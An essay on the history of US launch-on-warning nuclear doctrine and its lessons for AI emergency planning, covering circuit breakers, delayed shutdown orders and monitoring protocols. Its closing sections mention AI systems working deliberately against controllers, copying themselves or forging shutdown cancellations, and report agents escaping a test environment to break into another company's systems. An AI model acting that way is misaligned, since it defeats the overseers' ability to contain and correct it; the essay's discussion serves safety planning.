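On RAND's figures, a 30% chance of launch in time would have added only 48 missiles. To cut survival to 10% with two warheads aimed at each silo, the Soviet Union would have needed each warhead to have about a 68% chance of destroying its target. Builder and colleagues gave a warhead from the newest Minuteman an 18% chance against the latest type of Soviet silo, and wrote that the Soviet missile force had the same problem. They thought the fears about Minuteman were exaggerated, though they expected Soviet accuracy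 to improve.

An attacker could not simply send more warheads, because one nuclear explosion can wreck the next incoming warhead, an effect weapons designers call fratricide. According to the RAND study, warheads aimed at the same silo had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart, while warheads for neighbouring silos had to arrive within about 10 to 18 seconds of each other. Two warheads per silo might just fit these limits, but three would not. Some specialists believed that dust and debris would then keep further warheads out for 30 to 60 minutes.

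The attacker could send a second wave later, but the surviving American missiles might launch in the meantime. That would not strictly be launch on warning, since warheads would already have landed, but it would use the same crews and procedures. The ability to launch quickly thus gave the missiles a chance to escape the first wave and also pushed the attacker towards a single wave that was too small to destroy everything.

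The average of 370 missiles also obscures the attacker's gamble, because the attacker in the example would face either 1,000 missiles or about 100. A government that could survive the smaller reply might not survive the larger one. The RAND report records a disagreement about how much this mattered. Some people thought a carefully planned attack was not believable because nobody could calculate its risks. Others thought deterrence planners had to consider even unlikely possibilities, and so could not count on the Soviet Union being afraid to gamble.

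A country can also strengthen its retaliation by building more missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, preferred this, at least in one angry outburst. A witness recalled him telling General Bernard Schriever, who ran Air Force weapons development, that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that required 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In the illustrative case, 1,000 of those 10,000 missiles would survive an attack.

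Matching the expected reply of 370 just by building more missiles would take a force of 3,700, or 2,700 extra. At RAND's 1975 price of about $11.5 million for each newly deployed Minuteman, the extra missiles would have cost some $31 billion, compared with about $19 billion for the whole Minuteman programme. Builder and colleagues wrote that the technical ability to launch on warning should not be costly.

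The formula leaves out submarines and bombers, which is the main reason to doubt that launch on warning added much. Even if a Soviet attack destroyed every silo, submarines at sea could still devastate Soviet cities. In December 1975, Kissinger told the National Security Council that the Soviets would find it very hard to attack the silos successfully. He said the United States could respond with submarines and bombers, and could also launch the Minutemen on warning, which alone would cause 80 million Soviet casualties.

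If submarines already deterred the Soviet Union, a few hundred extra land-based missiles would matter little. Supporters could reply that perceptions mattered too. In 1971, some members of a National Security Council committee reviewing the threat wondered how American leaders would behave in a crisis if they believed much of their force was vulnerable. A president who feared losing the Minutemen might back down even if the submarines could still retaliate.

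### A capability without a promise

In the arithmetic, deterrence depends on the attacker's estimate of q, so the president's private intentions matter only if the attacker can guess them. The United States could therefore build a launch-on-warning capability, with sensors, trained crews and a strike plan, all of which Soviet intelligence might notice, while leaving the president free to hold fire. A launch-on-warning doctrine also commits the government to launch when the warning comes.

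Most people who made the case wanted the ability to launch before the missiles landed, but not a doctrine of doing so. Perez wrote that he was "not advocating" adoption, and Brown did not necessarily support a doctrine either. Builder and colleagues recommended developing the ability "so that no adversary would dare assume" that the missiles would stay in their silos. But they did not want American retaliation to depend on using it, which they called "an awesome commitment". They also thought a president could declare an emergency readiness to launch during a crisis, to warn the other side without firing anything.

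The RAND authors did want some of the decision made beforehand. Because there would be so little time, they said, a believable process needed criteria already in place for how large an attack had to be before the president considered launching and how certain the evidence had to be. Their example was to wait for confirmed reports from several sources that many Soviet warheads had exploded in the American heartland. By then it would be too late to launch on warning in the strict sense, and perhaps too late to save many of the missiles. A strict test protects against error partly by reducing q.

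People who plan for AI emergencies can also separate the ability to act from a commitment to act. A government could install the means to cut off a data centre, rehearse using it and write down what evidence it would want before doing so, without promising to act on the first alarm.

In 1972, President Nixon publicly rejected "sole reliance" on launch on warning because it would "force us to live at the edge of a precipice". His careful wording did not rule out launching on warning in some circumstances, or building the means to do so.

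In December 1975, officials explained the reasons for the ambiguity more frankly among themselves. At the meeting where Kissinger gave his casualty figure, Fred Iklé, who ran the government's arms control agency, called launch on warning dangerous and prone to accidents. Kissinger answered that the command system could prevent any launch without the president's authority. He and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow unsure whether the United States had such a policy. Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's successor as national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational to the Soviets".

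Saying little avoided the problems of publicly promising either to launch or not to launch. A promise to launch would have committed the president and caused an uproar at home. The RAND authors expected fierce opposition to any declared policy, since an accident could in theory start a nuclear war. If the United States had promised not to launch, Soviet planners would have set q at zero, and the country would have given up the deterrent for nothing in return.

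It also left Soviet officials to draw their own conclusions, and there is some evidence of what those were. In 1969 Georgy Arbatov, the head of the Soviet institute that studied the United States, told Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff that neither side would wait if warned of an attack, and that each "would simply empty out its silos". The next spring Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet arms negotiator, said that new warning systems would allow governments to launch before the enemy's missiles struck. When Gerard Smith, his American counterpart, asked whether governments should plan to do this, General Nikolai Ogarkov complained privately to an American general that a military man ought to know the answer. Ogarkov suggested that American military manuals already assumed launch on warning.

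These remarks suggest that informed Soviet officials took the possibility seriously nearly a decade before the United States put a specific option in its war plan. They are the best declassified evidence for the deterrence argument, but they are weak evidence. Arbatov and Semenov were talking to Americans and may have been trying to influence them. No available document shows a Soviet leader deciding against an attack on the Minutemen because the silos might be empty.

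Gerard Smith accepted that Soviet uncertainty about American policy had some deterrent value and might even help in the talks, but he thought a "mistaken view" of that policy carried more risk than benefit. In May 1970 he quoted to the Soviet side Defence Secretary Melvin Laird's hope that no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, had a related objection to Brown's proposal. He feared that launch on warning might encourage one side or the other to act too quickly in a crisis.

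The distinction between being able to launch on warning and having a policy of doing so was also less clear in the missile fields than in Washington. Blair, the former launch officer, remembered that in the early 1970s "the whole force and command system were geared to this timing". Presidents could still choose to wait, but the crews trained mainly for cases in which the president did not.

### How the option entered the war plan

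Much of the hardware for launch on warning arrived before officials had settled the policy. In November 1961 McNamara assured Senator John Stennis that 15 minutes of radar warning would be enough to assess an attack, convene the president and senior officials, send the order, and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the early Atlas missiles. In *Launch on Warning*, Burr (2001) doubts that this was practical, because crews could launch an Atlas quickly only if they had already fuelled it.

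The Minuteman burned solid fuel, so it did not have that problem. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that the first 20 Minutemen could launch within 30 seconds once on normal alert. In the summer of 1962, McNamara had refused to deploy early-warning satellites, arguing that they cost too much and duplicated other systems, and that hardened silos made early warning less important.

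In 1968 planners at Strategic Air Command considered "fire on warning". They worried about a pindown attack, in which Soviet submarines would explode warheads above the missile fields so that Minuteman missiles could not launch safely. They concluded that firing on warning was the best military answer but "politically unacceptable". They expected the objections to weaken as sensors improved and decision procedures became faster.

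Better satellites came into service in the early 1970s, and by the middle of the decade the Air Force was planning to demonstrate launch on warning by firing a Minuteman from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California in response to a satellite warning. Wallace Henderson, a Pentagon official, supported the test because it would "add credibility" to official statements that the country could launch on warning. In the formula's terms, it would have raised the Soviet estimate of q. But Henderson also warned that it might revive "emotional responses in Congress". Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defence, cancelled the test.

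The Carter administration then reviewed all of American nuclear strategy. A Pentagon study of June 1978 found that a believable ability to launch under attack might strengthen deterrence by making Soviet leaders very uncertain about a first strike, but that it was no substitute for a less vulnerable missile force. Brown, by then defence secretary, approved a recommendation to treat launch under attack as "an interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence", with an option using only land-based missiles ready in 1981 or 1982.

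The version of the SIOP that took effect on 1 October 1979 included a Minuteman-only option. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also added launch under attack to their official dictionary of military terms, and their definition did not require waiting for a nuclear explosion on American soil.

The review had asked for a launch-under-attack option that would threaten a broad range of military and command targets while killing as few civilians as possible. But William Odom, an Army officer on the White House national security staff, complained that the version in the plan was aimed at empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets. The RAND analysts had warned in 1975 that silos were probably poor targets for missiles that had little chance of destroying them. The attacker's arithmetic counts the missiles in the reply but ignores what they would hit, so a reply of 370 missiles could do much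 less damage to Soviet forces than the number implies. The planners later added bombers and submarine missiles to the option, after Strategic Air Command persuaded Brown that the Minutemen alone could not achieve the war plan's objectives.

Under President Carter's Presidential Directive 59 of July 1980, launch on warning was still not American policy, but the president was to have pre-planned options in case vulnerable missiles came under attack. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 of 1981 stated that the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it still aimed to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty" about how the country would respond.

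Reagan's directive required readiness to launch bombers, which could be recalled, as soon as a warning came. It left open whether to launch missiles on warning.

The uncertainty probably hid a weakness in the command system as well as an intention. The Pentagon's study of a submarine attack on that system, from the same year, found that the chance of reliably carrying out a launch under attack was "extremely low". A Soviet planner who had read it would have set q close to zero for that kind of attack. The deterrent worked best on an enemy who knew about the satellites and the fast missiles but much less about the communications needed to order a launch.

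The United States kept this posture after the Soviet Union collapsed. George W. Bush, campaigning in 2000, called the ability to launch within minutes of warning an "unnecessary vestige" of the Cold War, and Barack Obama asked for launch under attack to play a smaller role, but neither changed the missiles' readiness. Congress had made that harder with defence legislation that, from 1996 onwards, barred the executive branch from taking the missiles off alert on its own.

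### Where the three largest nuclear powers stand now

The most recent explicit American position appears to be the Biden administration's 2022 statement that presidents do not have to rely on launching under attack. The Pentagon is now rewriting its guidance on nuclear use, but public discussion has focused on smaller wars. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the revision will emphasise tactical weapons and limited strikes. It may also give less weight to destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can fire.

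Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a conference in August 2026 that he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". According to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026), he regards a regional nuclear conflict as a greater danger than a surprise mass strike. Launch on warning exists to deal with a surprise mass strike, and one of the main military reasons for launching quickly is to destroy enemy missiles before they fly. A strategy that placed less weight on both could make prompt launch less important, though no official has announced such a change.

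In a letter of 24 November 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley urged the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop the new Pentagon strategy because leaders may find low-yield weapons more "usable" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*).

Russia's position is somewhat clearer. Vladimir Putin's remarks at the Valdai Discussion Club in October 2018 strongly suggested that Russia plans to strike back on warning. Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies as a condition that could lead to nuclear use. That wording permits launch on warning but does not require it, much like the American position.

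China's nuclear posture is changing the most. For decades China kept about 200 warheads, stored them apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack, so a few extra minutes of warning would have made little difference. *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026) traces the shift through Chinese military writing. A 2013 text from the Academy of Military Science allowed a rapid counterstrike once China was certain that an enemy had launched nuclear missiles, even before they landed. The text presented this as consistent with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since the enemy would already have attacked. In 2019 Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said launch on warning would break that promise and called on all nuclear powers to give it up.

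The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) concludes that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is similar to launch on warning. China's satellites can reportedly detect an approaching intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. China has probably loaded more than 100 silos with missiles suited to the purpose, and in December 2024 it fired several such missiles in quick succession from a training centre.

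In a July 2025 study that Gorgoń cites, the American specialists David Logan and Phillip Saunders concluded that China already had the sensors needed for launch on warning, forces that could launch within minutes and a chain of command that could decide in time. But the sensors may be a weak point. Estimates of the number of warning satellites range from three to five, and if there are only three, losing one could blind the system.

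Beijing has not confirmed any of this. Its arms control white paper of November 2025, as published by China Daily, says China is improving its "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that this stops short of confirming the Pentagon's claim. Chinese white papers have used the phrase "rapid response" since 2004, and the Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American think tank, noted that it could mean retaliating quickly after absorbing a strike. When asked about the loaded silos in December 2025, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not directly comment on the details, The Edge Singapore reported. He accused Washington of looking for a pretext to upgrade its own forces.

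The arithmetic helps explain why China might want the capability. With 100 missiles in silos, and the same invented values of s and q as before, the number China could expect to fire back rises from 10 to 37. An adversary with missile defences might hope to stop 10. Chinese officials, like Kissinger and Scowcroft in 1975, may see little reason to tell that adversary whether to expect 10 or 37.

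## The case for being able to wait

Launch on warning works only if the president decides before the warheads land. Its opponents saw that deadline as a design flaw. If enough weapons and enough of the people authorized to order their use could survive an attack, a president could take hours or days to decide and would not have to trust the first report.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued for being able to wait while the United States was still building its first missile-warning radars. He wrote that decisions, not accidents, cause war. A radar might mistake a meteor for a missile, but someone still has to order the launch, and that person hurries only because firing second looks disastrous. A country whose weapons can survive a surprise attack can wait for better evidence. Its enemy then has less reason to fear a hasty launch, so it can wait too.

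Forces that can survive an attack reduce the harm of waiting, so a president who has them can insist on stronger proof before launching. Let p be the chance that a warning is real, F the harm from launching on a false alarm, and W the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. Launching early makes sense only if pW is greater than (1 − p)F, which means p must be greater than F/(F + W). If W equals F, the president should launch whenever the warning is more likely true than false. If W is a tenth of F, p must be above about 91%, and if W is a hundredth of F, above about 99%.

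The calculation starts when the alarm sounds, so it leaves out the main argument for launch on warning, that the ability to launch quickly may prevent the attack. Schelling accepted that a force able to react within 15 minutes could be a strong deterrent, but he objected to the "awful choice" it created whenever a warning came in.

### From McNamara to Iklé

McNamara had said he would rather have 10,000 Minuteman missiles than launch on warning. The Air Force wanted 1,200, but he decided that 1,000 were enough and relied on hardened silos to protect them. After a briefing put American casualties from the Soviet reply at 30 million, Kennedy ruled out striking first. Without a first strike or a launch on warning, the United States would have to ride out an attack, so its missiles had to be able to survive one.

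McNamara opposed launch on warning more consistently than his department did. Around 1967 his aide Alain Enthoven listed "launch-on-warning tactics" among the many things Soviet planners had to worry about. McNamara still objected to launch on warning long after he left office, according to the National Security Archive.

Gerard Smith had doubts about quick launch even before McNamara took office. Around 1960, NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, wanted a European missile force that would be hard to destroy and could react two to five minutes after a warning. Smith, who then ran the State Department's policy planning staff, questioned why a force that was hard to destroy would need "instant reaction". In 1970, as chief American arms negotiator, he told the Soviet delegation that readings from warning systems were "possibly fallible" and that a plan to launch on them alone would be very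 dangerous.

Nitze, who was on the same delegation, said launch on warning had always been contrary to American strategy and would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, which is also when a false alarm would be easiest to believe. But he conceded that vulnerable silos might force the United States into it, and this is the weak point in McNamara's position. Hardened silos let a president wait only as long as Soviet warheads were too inaccurate to destroy them.

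In a January 1973 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Fred Iklé argued for giving up prompt retaliation because he thought nobody could predict that a fatal accident or an unauthorised act would never happen. He also recalled Winston Churchill's admission that deterrence does not cover lunatics, or dictators in the mood of Hitler in his last dugout. "Time is the best healer of mistakes, whether technical or human," Iklé wrote, whereas speed "denies opportunities for correction". Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, quotes the essay's main passages in Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011).

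Iklé's remedy also included precise conventional weapons and missile defences, though arms control advocates usually objected to missile defences. He later became the Pentagon's policy chief under Reagan, who did not rule out launching on warning.

### Why Brown's Pentagon called it an interim measure

The Pentagon analysts who studied launch under attack in June 1978 apparently concluded that the United States could already do it. They saw its value as a deterrent but doubted that it was a good way to keep the missile force effective. The president and every potential successor would have to know the attack-assessment system thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. If communications with the president failed, the government would need a way to transfer authority quickly to a properly briefed survivor, which raised constitutional questions.

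They also objected on principle, writing that a president could decide in a few minutes to retaliate but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". A separate targeting review directed by the Pentagon official Leon Sloss warned against forcing a president into a "use or lose" choice when there were other options.

These objections help explain why Harold Brown, as defence secretary, approved launch under attack only as an interim measure. In a passage preserved in White House records, his department predicted that the silo missiles would become vulnerable in the early 1980s and remain so for a number of years, even if it moved quickly to base them more safely. Launch under attack would help deter the Soviet Union during those years. It could not replace safer basing, which would let missiles survive even if the president did nothing, because it protected them only if he received a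 correct warning and acted on it in time.

The interim measure was adopted earlier than planned and has remained in place. Brown's department had not meant to put the option into the war plan until it fitted the plan's other parts, but the SIOP of October 1979 already contained a version. The safer basing was never introduced, and the 400 remaining Minutemen are still in fixed silos. Brown and Lewis cite the Air Force's experience with two new missiles in the 1980s, the MX and the Small ICBM, as a reason to doubt that it could afford a mobile fleet.

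People who write emergency plans for AI could repeat this pattern. If a government lets officials cut off AI systems on thin evidence because its monitoring is poor, it should set a date to reconsider that authority. Otherwise the authority may outlast the poor monitoring, or become an excuse not to improve it.

### Odom's memorandum

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre brought Colonel William Odom into an emergency telephone conference. Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He told Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine missile with high confidence and calculated that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. It was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M.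 Phone Call* (2022) quotes his remark that the incident made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

Five days later he asked Brzezinski to get the new launch-under-attack option withdrawn. In his memorandum, *Launch From Under Attack* (White House, 1979), he called the warning system "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He was more troubled by the high probability that the Soviet Union would attack the warning system itself. He also worried that news of the option would leak and look like an admission of strategic inferiority by an administration that publicly favoured controlling escalation.

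One of his objections would hold even if the warning were perfect. Suppose a president launched under attack and decided a few minutes later to order one of the SIOP's much larger strikes. The first explosions over the Soviet Union would destroy many of the American warheads arriving behind them, the same fratricide that made it hard for Soviet planners to attack the American silos. Using the quick option, which was aimed partly at empty silos, might therefore spoil the better-planned strike that followed.

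The National Security Archive thinks the memorandum probably went no further than Brzezinski's desk.

### Forces that can wait

Bruce Blair developed the objection into a detailed plan. In 2018 he called a six-minute deadline for deciding on nuclear retaliation "ridiculous". He thought part of the problem was that the procedures pushed the president towards launching, which officers call "jamming" the president. Blair quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that riding out an attack was official policy but that commanders never accepted it in practice. Instead, Butler said, they built a system that "invariably" pushed the president towards launching before the first enemy warhead landed.

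*The End of Nuclear Warfighting* (Blair, Sleight and Foley, 2018) proposed giving up the silo missiles and relying on five new submarines, with three normally at sea. Each would carry 16 missiles with eight warheads apiece, so the three at sea would have 384 warheads. The plan lists 445 targets and assumes that conventional weapons and cyberattacks could deal with 30% of them, which leaves about 311 for nuclear weapons. Three submarines could cover these, but if an enemy sank one, the other two would have only 256 warheads. The plan therefore also includes the two submarines in port, which could go to sea in a crisis, and a reserve of 40 bombers.

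Submarines already carry more than half of the deployed American arsenal, according to *No President Should Have Absolute Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons*, and Blair thought they could wait months for orders, but someone still has to give those orders. Blair and colleagues wanted the first minutes of a crisis spent moving the president and possible successors to command centres that could survive an attack, where they could weigh their options with better information. The United States already has underground sites at Raven Rock and Mount Weather, command aircraft, and planes that can pass launch orders to the missiles. Blair's group wanted the budget for new nuclear equipment to fund sturdier communications first, ahead of new bombers and missiles.

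The plan would also lower alert levels, so that most weapons would need 24 to 72 hours of preparation before launch. Maintenance crews could switch off the launch circuits in the silos, and would have to return to switch them back on. They could also store the warheads separately. Submarines at sea could operate under looser requirements for speed, depth and constant radio contact, and their crews could remove the devices that supply power to eject the missiles. Blair and colleagues say British submarines already operate on days' notice to launch. President George H. W. Bush set an American precedent when he took all the bombers off day-to-day alert in September 1991.

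Protecting weapons from attack can create other dangers. From 1958 through the 1960s, Strategic Air Command kept some of its bombers in the air at all times so that Soviet missiles could not destroy them on the ground. Schelling wrote that this practice might cause more accidents and still make an accidental war less likely, because a president with bombers safely in the air would feel less pressure to react to an unclear warning. B-52s crashed in Kentucky in 1959, in North Carolina and California in 1961, and while refuelling over Spain in 1966, and the Air Force eventually ended the flights.

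### Decide under attack

Blair's plan would take decades and require the United States to give up most of its nuclear weapons. A much smaller change would give the president a third choice besides launching at once and holding fire. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Admiral James Winnefeld (2019) called this option "decide under attack". He had commanded NORAD, served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and watched many exercises in which a president would have had to decide within minutes.

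Under his proposal, a president who is unsure about a warning orders a strike that begins a few hours later. The strike uses submarine missiles, bombers that took off immediately and any silo missiles that survived. If no warheads land, the president cancels the order. If they land and the president dies, the strike goes ahead. The table compares the three choices.

| | Launch at once | Hold fire | Give a delayed order |
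|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | The United States retaliates | It may never retaliate if the president dies | It retaliates hours later, even if the president dies |
| The alarm is false | It starts a nuclear war by mistake | A close call | The president cancels the order |

The proposal to order a delayed strike works because a false alarm leaves the means of cancelling the order intact, while a real attack may destroy them. It also makes retaliation the default. If a president holds fire and is then killed, no strike happens unless a successor or a commander with advance authority acts. If the president has already ordered a delayed strike, it goes ahead unless someone stops it.

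Winnefeld saw one remaining danger, that a false alarm and a launch order could coincide with the loss of the entire command system, or with a president becoming incapacitated with no successor at hand. He thought the odds minuscule, which is reasonable if these are unrelated accidents, but an enemy or a terrorist group could cause them together. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, accept that someone might make several warning systems show a convincing false attack and then disrupt communications to prevent a cancellation. They answer that some channels would still work, since no warheads would have landed, and that officials would have hours to find one that did. The cancellation would still have to reach submarines, which are hard to contact because seawater blocks most radio signals.

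Winnefeld would keep immediate launch as an option for a president who is certain. Falcone and colleagues want to replace it with "decide under attack" because they think that just having the option puts pressure on the president to use it. They also worry about machine learning in warning systems. Real missile attacks are so rare that developers would have to train the software largely on simulations, and operators who had seen it correctly report "no attack" thousands of times might trust it too much when it reported an attack.

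The two versions also treat bombers differently. Winnefeld would send them up immediately. Falcone and colleagues suggest that a president might keep them grounded to avoid alarming the other side, and launch them only if the warning looked more reliable. Bombers are easy to destroy on a runway, but sending them up may look like the start of an attack.

A delayed order could also be useful in an AI emergency. A company could schedule a shutdown to begin in an hour unless a named person cancelled it. The shutdown would then go ahead even if the board could not decide what to do, and engineers would have time to discover a false alarm. The plan would work only if the AI system could not use that hour to copy itself elsewhere or forge the cancellation.

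### What waiting could cost

The most serious reply is that an attack may leave the weapons intact but destroy the means of ordering their use. Radio, cables and satellite links can all fail after nuclear explosions. After Congress demanded a study, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) wrote *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* for the Pentagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre. They judged an attack on the national leadership to be the most worrying threat to decision time. They also judged that a president's loss of contact with the forces could create pressure to launch early.

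Blair's remedy also takes up some of the time it is meant to save. He estimated that a president had only about ten minutes to get safely away from the White House, and could not easily take part in a secure conference while running for a helicopter. A president who leaves must therefore be willing to postpone the decision, and must trust that communications will work on arrival. Winnefeld warned that if the president died first, getting a usable order from a successor would be very difficult. Blair and colleagues called the repair of the command system an "immense but surmountable challenge". The National Security Archive called the Reagan administration's similar ambition a nearly Sisyphean task.

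Supporters of waiting argue that the United States could retaliate even after a first strike on its land-based missiles. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survived such a strike. They also cite an analysis which found that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target after a Russian attack than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty. Even if the simulations were too optimistic, the United States would still have its submarines.

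But Chambers and colleagues list two reasons to launch quickly besides saving the silo missiles: restoring deterrence after an enemy has used nuclear weapons, and destroying enemy weapons before the enemy can fire them. Having submarines that can wait for months doesn't remove the second reason, because the enemy can still fire in the meantime. Blair's group would give up attacks on nuclear forces altogether and aim instead at leadership sites, refineries, power plants and banking networks, none of which the United States would need to destroy quickly. Whether a president can wait therefore depends partly on what the weapons are for, since a president who wants to use them to limit the damage from a war will always have reasons to hurry.

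Chambers and colleagues recommended keeping the ability to launch promptly, because giving it up would deprive a president of an option in extreme circumstances and show adversaries and allies that the option was gone. But they also wanted more survivable forces and communications, better-prepared advisers, and conference procedures that did not press the president to decide.

The argument over lower alert levels is about what would happen in a crisis. If both countries had taken their missiles off alert, each might rush to put them back on alert, and the one that finished first might be tempted to attack. In 1998 the Defense Science Board called it "unwise in the extreme" to disturb the stability of the force by lowering alert levels.

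Blair and colleagues replied that winning such a race would gain nothing. As long as each side had weapons that could survive and strike back, even a day or more later, the faster country would still face devastating retaliation. This argument is convincing for American submarines at sea but less so for Russia, which keeps more of its weapons on land. Russian leaders who saw American crews putting warheads back on missiles might doubt that enough of their own would survive. Schelling had noticed the reverse problem in 1960: once both sides are on high alert, neither wants to be the first to stand down. He suggested that they work out a joint timetable for standing down before any crisis began.

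Brown and Lewis accept that physical changes could make a crisis worse and propose changing the plans first. The president would tell the military to prepare and rehearse for retaliation that would take place over days. Some submarines would stay on alert so that the president would have time to confirm the size and origin of an attack. This would avoid a race to restore the forces, but a president could reverse the instruction as easily as any other.

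### Why Bush and Obama left it in place

George W. Bush and Barack Obama both campaigned against keeping nuclear weapons on high alert. In May 2000 Bush said the United States should take as many weapons as possible off "high-alert, hair-trigger status", because keeping so many ready might create unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorised launch. His administration's 2002 nuclear policy review concluded that the forces were not on a hair trigger and that the safeguards were rigorous. Strategic Command has also rejected the phrase "hair trigger" because of the safeguards. These make an unauthorised launch unlikely, but they offer little protection if a president gives a valid order because of a false alarm.

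Obama promised in 2007 to work with Russia to take both countries' missiles off hair-trigger alert, which made the change depend partly on Moscow. His 2010 review kept the alert levels, on the grounds that an enemy might attack before the United States had finished returning its forces to alert. It proposed to spend more on the command system, study safer ways to base the missiles, and continue to aim them at the open ocean in peacetime, in case one launched by accident.

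Obama's 2013 nuclear guidance recognised that a disarming surprise attack had become much less likely. It told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack but to retain the ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy*. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reports that two Obama officials defended the alert levels in October 2015. They cited classified Pentagon studies of a "re-alerting race" and said that lowering them would bring no benefit, because American forces could already survive an attack and retaliate.

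Blair and the officials both started from the forces' ability to survive an attack. Blair thought this meant the president had no need to launch quickly, while the officials thought it meant nobody would attack, so nothing needed to change. The officials' argument addresses a deliberate attack, but Blair was mainly worried about one launched by mistake.

The National Security Archive suspects that Bush and Obama also wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon, and Congress had already restricted what they could do alone. In 2018 the House of Representatives asked for a study of reducing the role of launch under attack. A compromise with the Senate changed this to a study of giving the president more time to decide, which led to the work by Chambers and colleagues. Blair wrote that year that, despite Obama's instructions, nuclear exercises still put the president under pressure to decide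 quickly.

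## What is planned for AI emergencies that move fast

People who plan for AI emergencies also argue about speed. Some want safeguards that act at once, without waiting for a person. Others think a named official should have to give the order, partly because shutting down a widely used AI system could do serious harm. Others concentrate on preparation, so that less depends on how quickly anyone decides. A plan can combine these approaches and vary them by emergency.

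### Circuit breakers

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) divides emergencies by cause. In adversarial loss of control, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it. In accidental loss of control, no system does this deliberately, but AI systems might interact faster than people can supervise them, or compete for electricity or money and use it up before anyone can intervene. Gruetzemacher expects an accidental emergency to end once something breaks the links between the systems. A machine can break them without a diagnosis of the fault.

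American stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when their readings leave the safe range. Circuit breakers for AI would also trip automatically, and operators could reset them quickly. A company could install automatic shutdown switches and limit how fast its AI systems may make decisions on their own. A government could prepare to split up networks or restrict computing power.

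If the circuit breaker fails or someone tampers with it, Gruetzemacher wants the AI system to disconnect. The American commander in the Atlantic could also treat a broken communications link as a signal to act, but a mistake there could have led to nuclear war, whereas operators can reconnect an AI system that was disconnected by mistake.

Some disconnections are harder to reverse than others, so Gruetzemacher's plan has three levels of severity. At the lowest, the response affects no more than one data centre. The middle level restricts important infrastructure, for example by cutting off parts of a network. The highest shuts down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could deprive billions of people of food, water and medical care. Gruetzemacher considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the highest level because a false alarm would be too destructive. Shutdowns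 on that scale would need very strong evidence and approval from the highest political authority.

One exception resembles the case for pre-delegation. An AI emergency might cut off the people who control the infrastructure, and Gruetzemacher suggests that there may then need to be a procedure for "defaulting to this without receipt of other directives", where "this" is the most extreme shutdown. Eisenhower's advisers faced the same problem when they asked who would order retaliation if no orders came from Washington. Planners might need the most destructive option when no leader can approve it, even though it is the option for which they most want a leader's approval.

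Dividing emergencies by cause is difficult in practice because responders may not know in the first few minutes whether they are dealing with an accident or an adversary. For an adversarial emergency, Gruetzemacher wants officials to approve increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. If responders mistake an adversary for an accident and reset the circuit breaker, they restore the adversary's network access. As a partial solution, Gruetzemacher proposes restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. The framework doesn't cover how to detect or verify an emergency, so it doesn't explain how responders would distinguish an accident from an adversary.

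### OpenAI's 30 minutes

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task. These agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new rule that the company then introduced for its emergency responders.

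OpenAI's process begins with software that monitors a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the software finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

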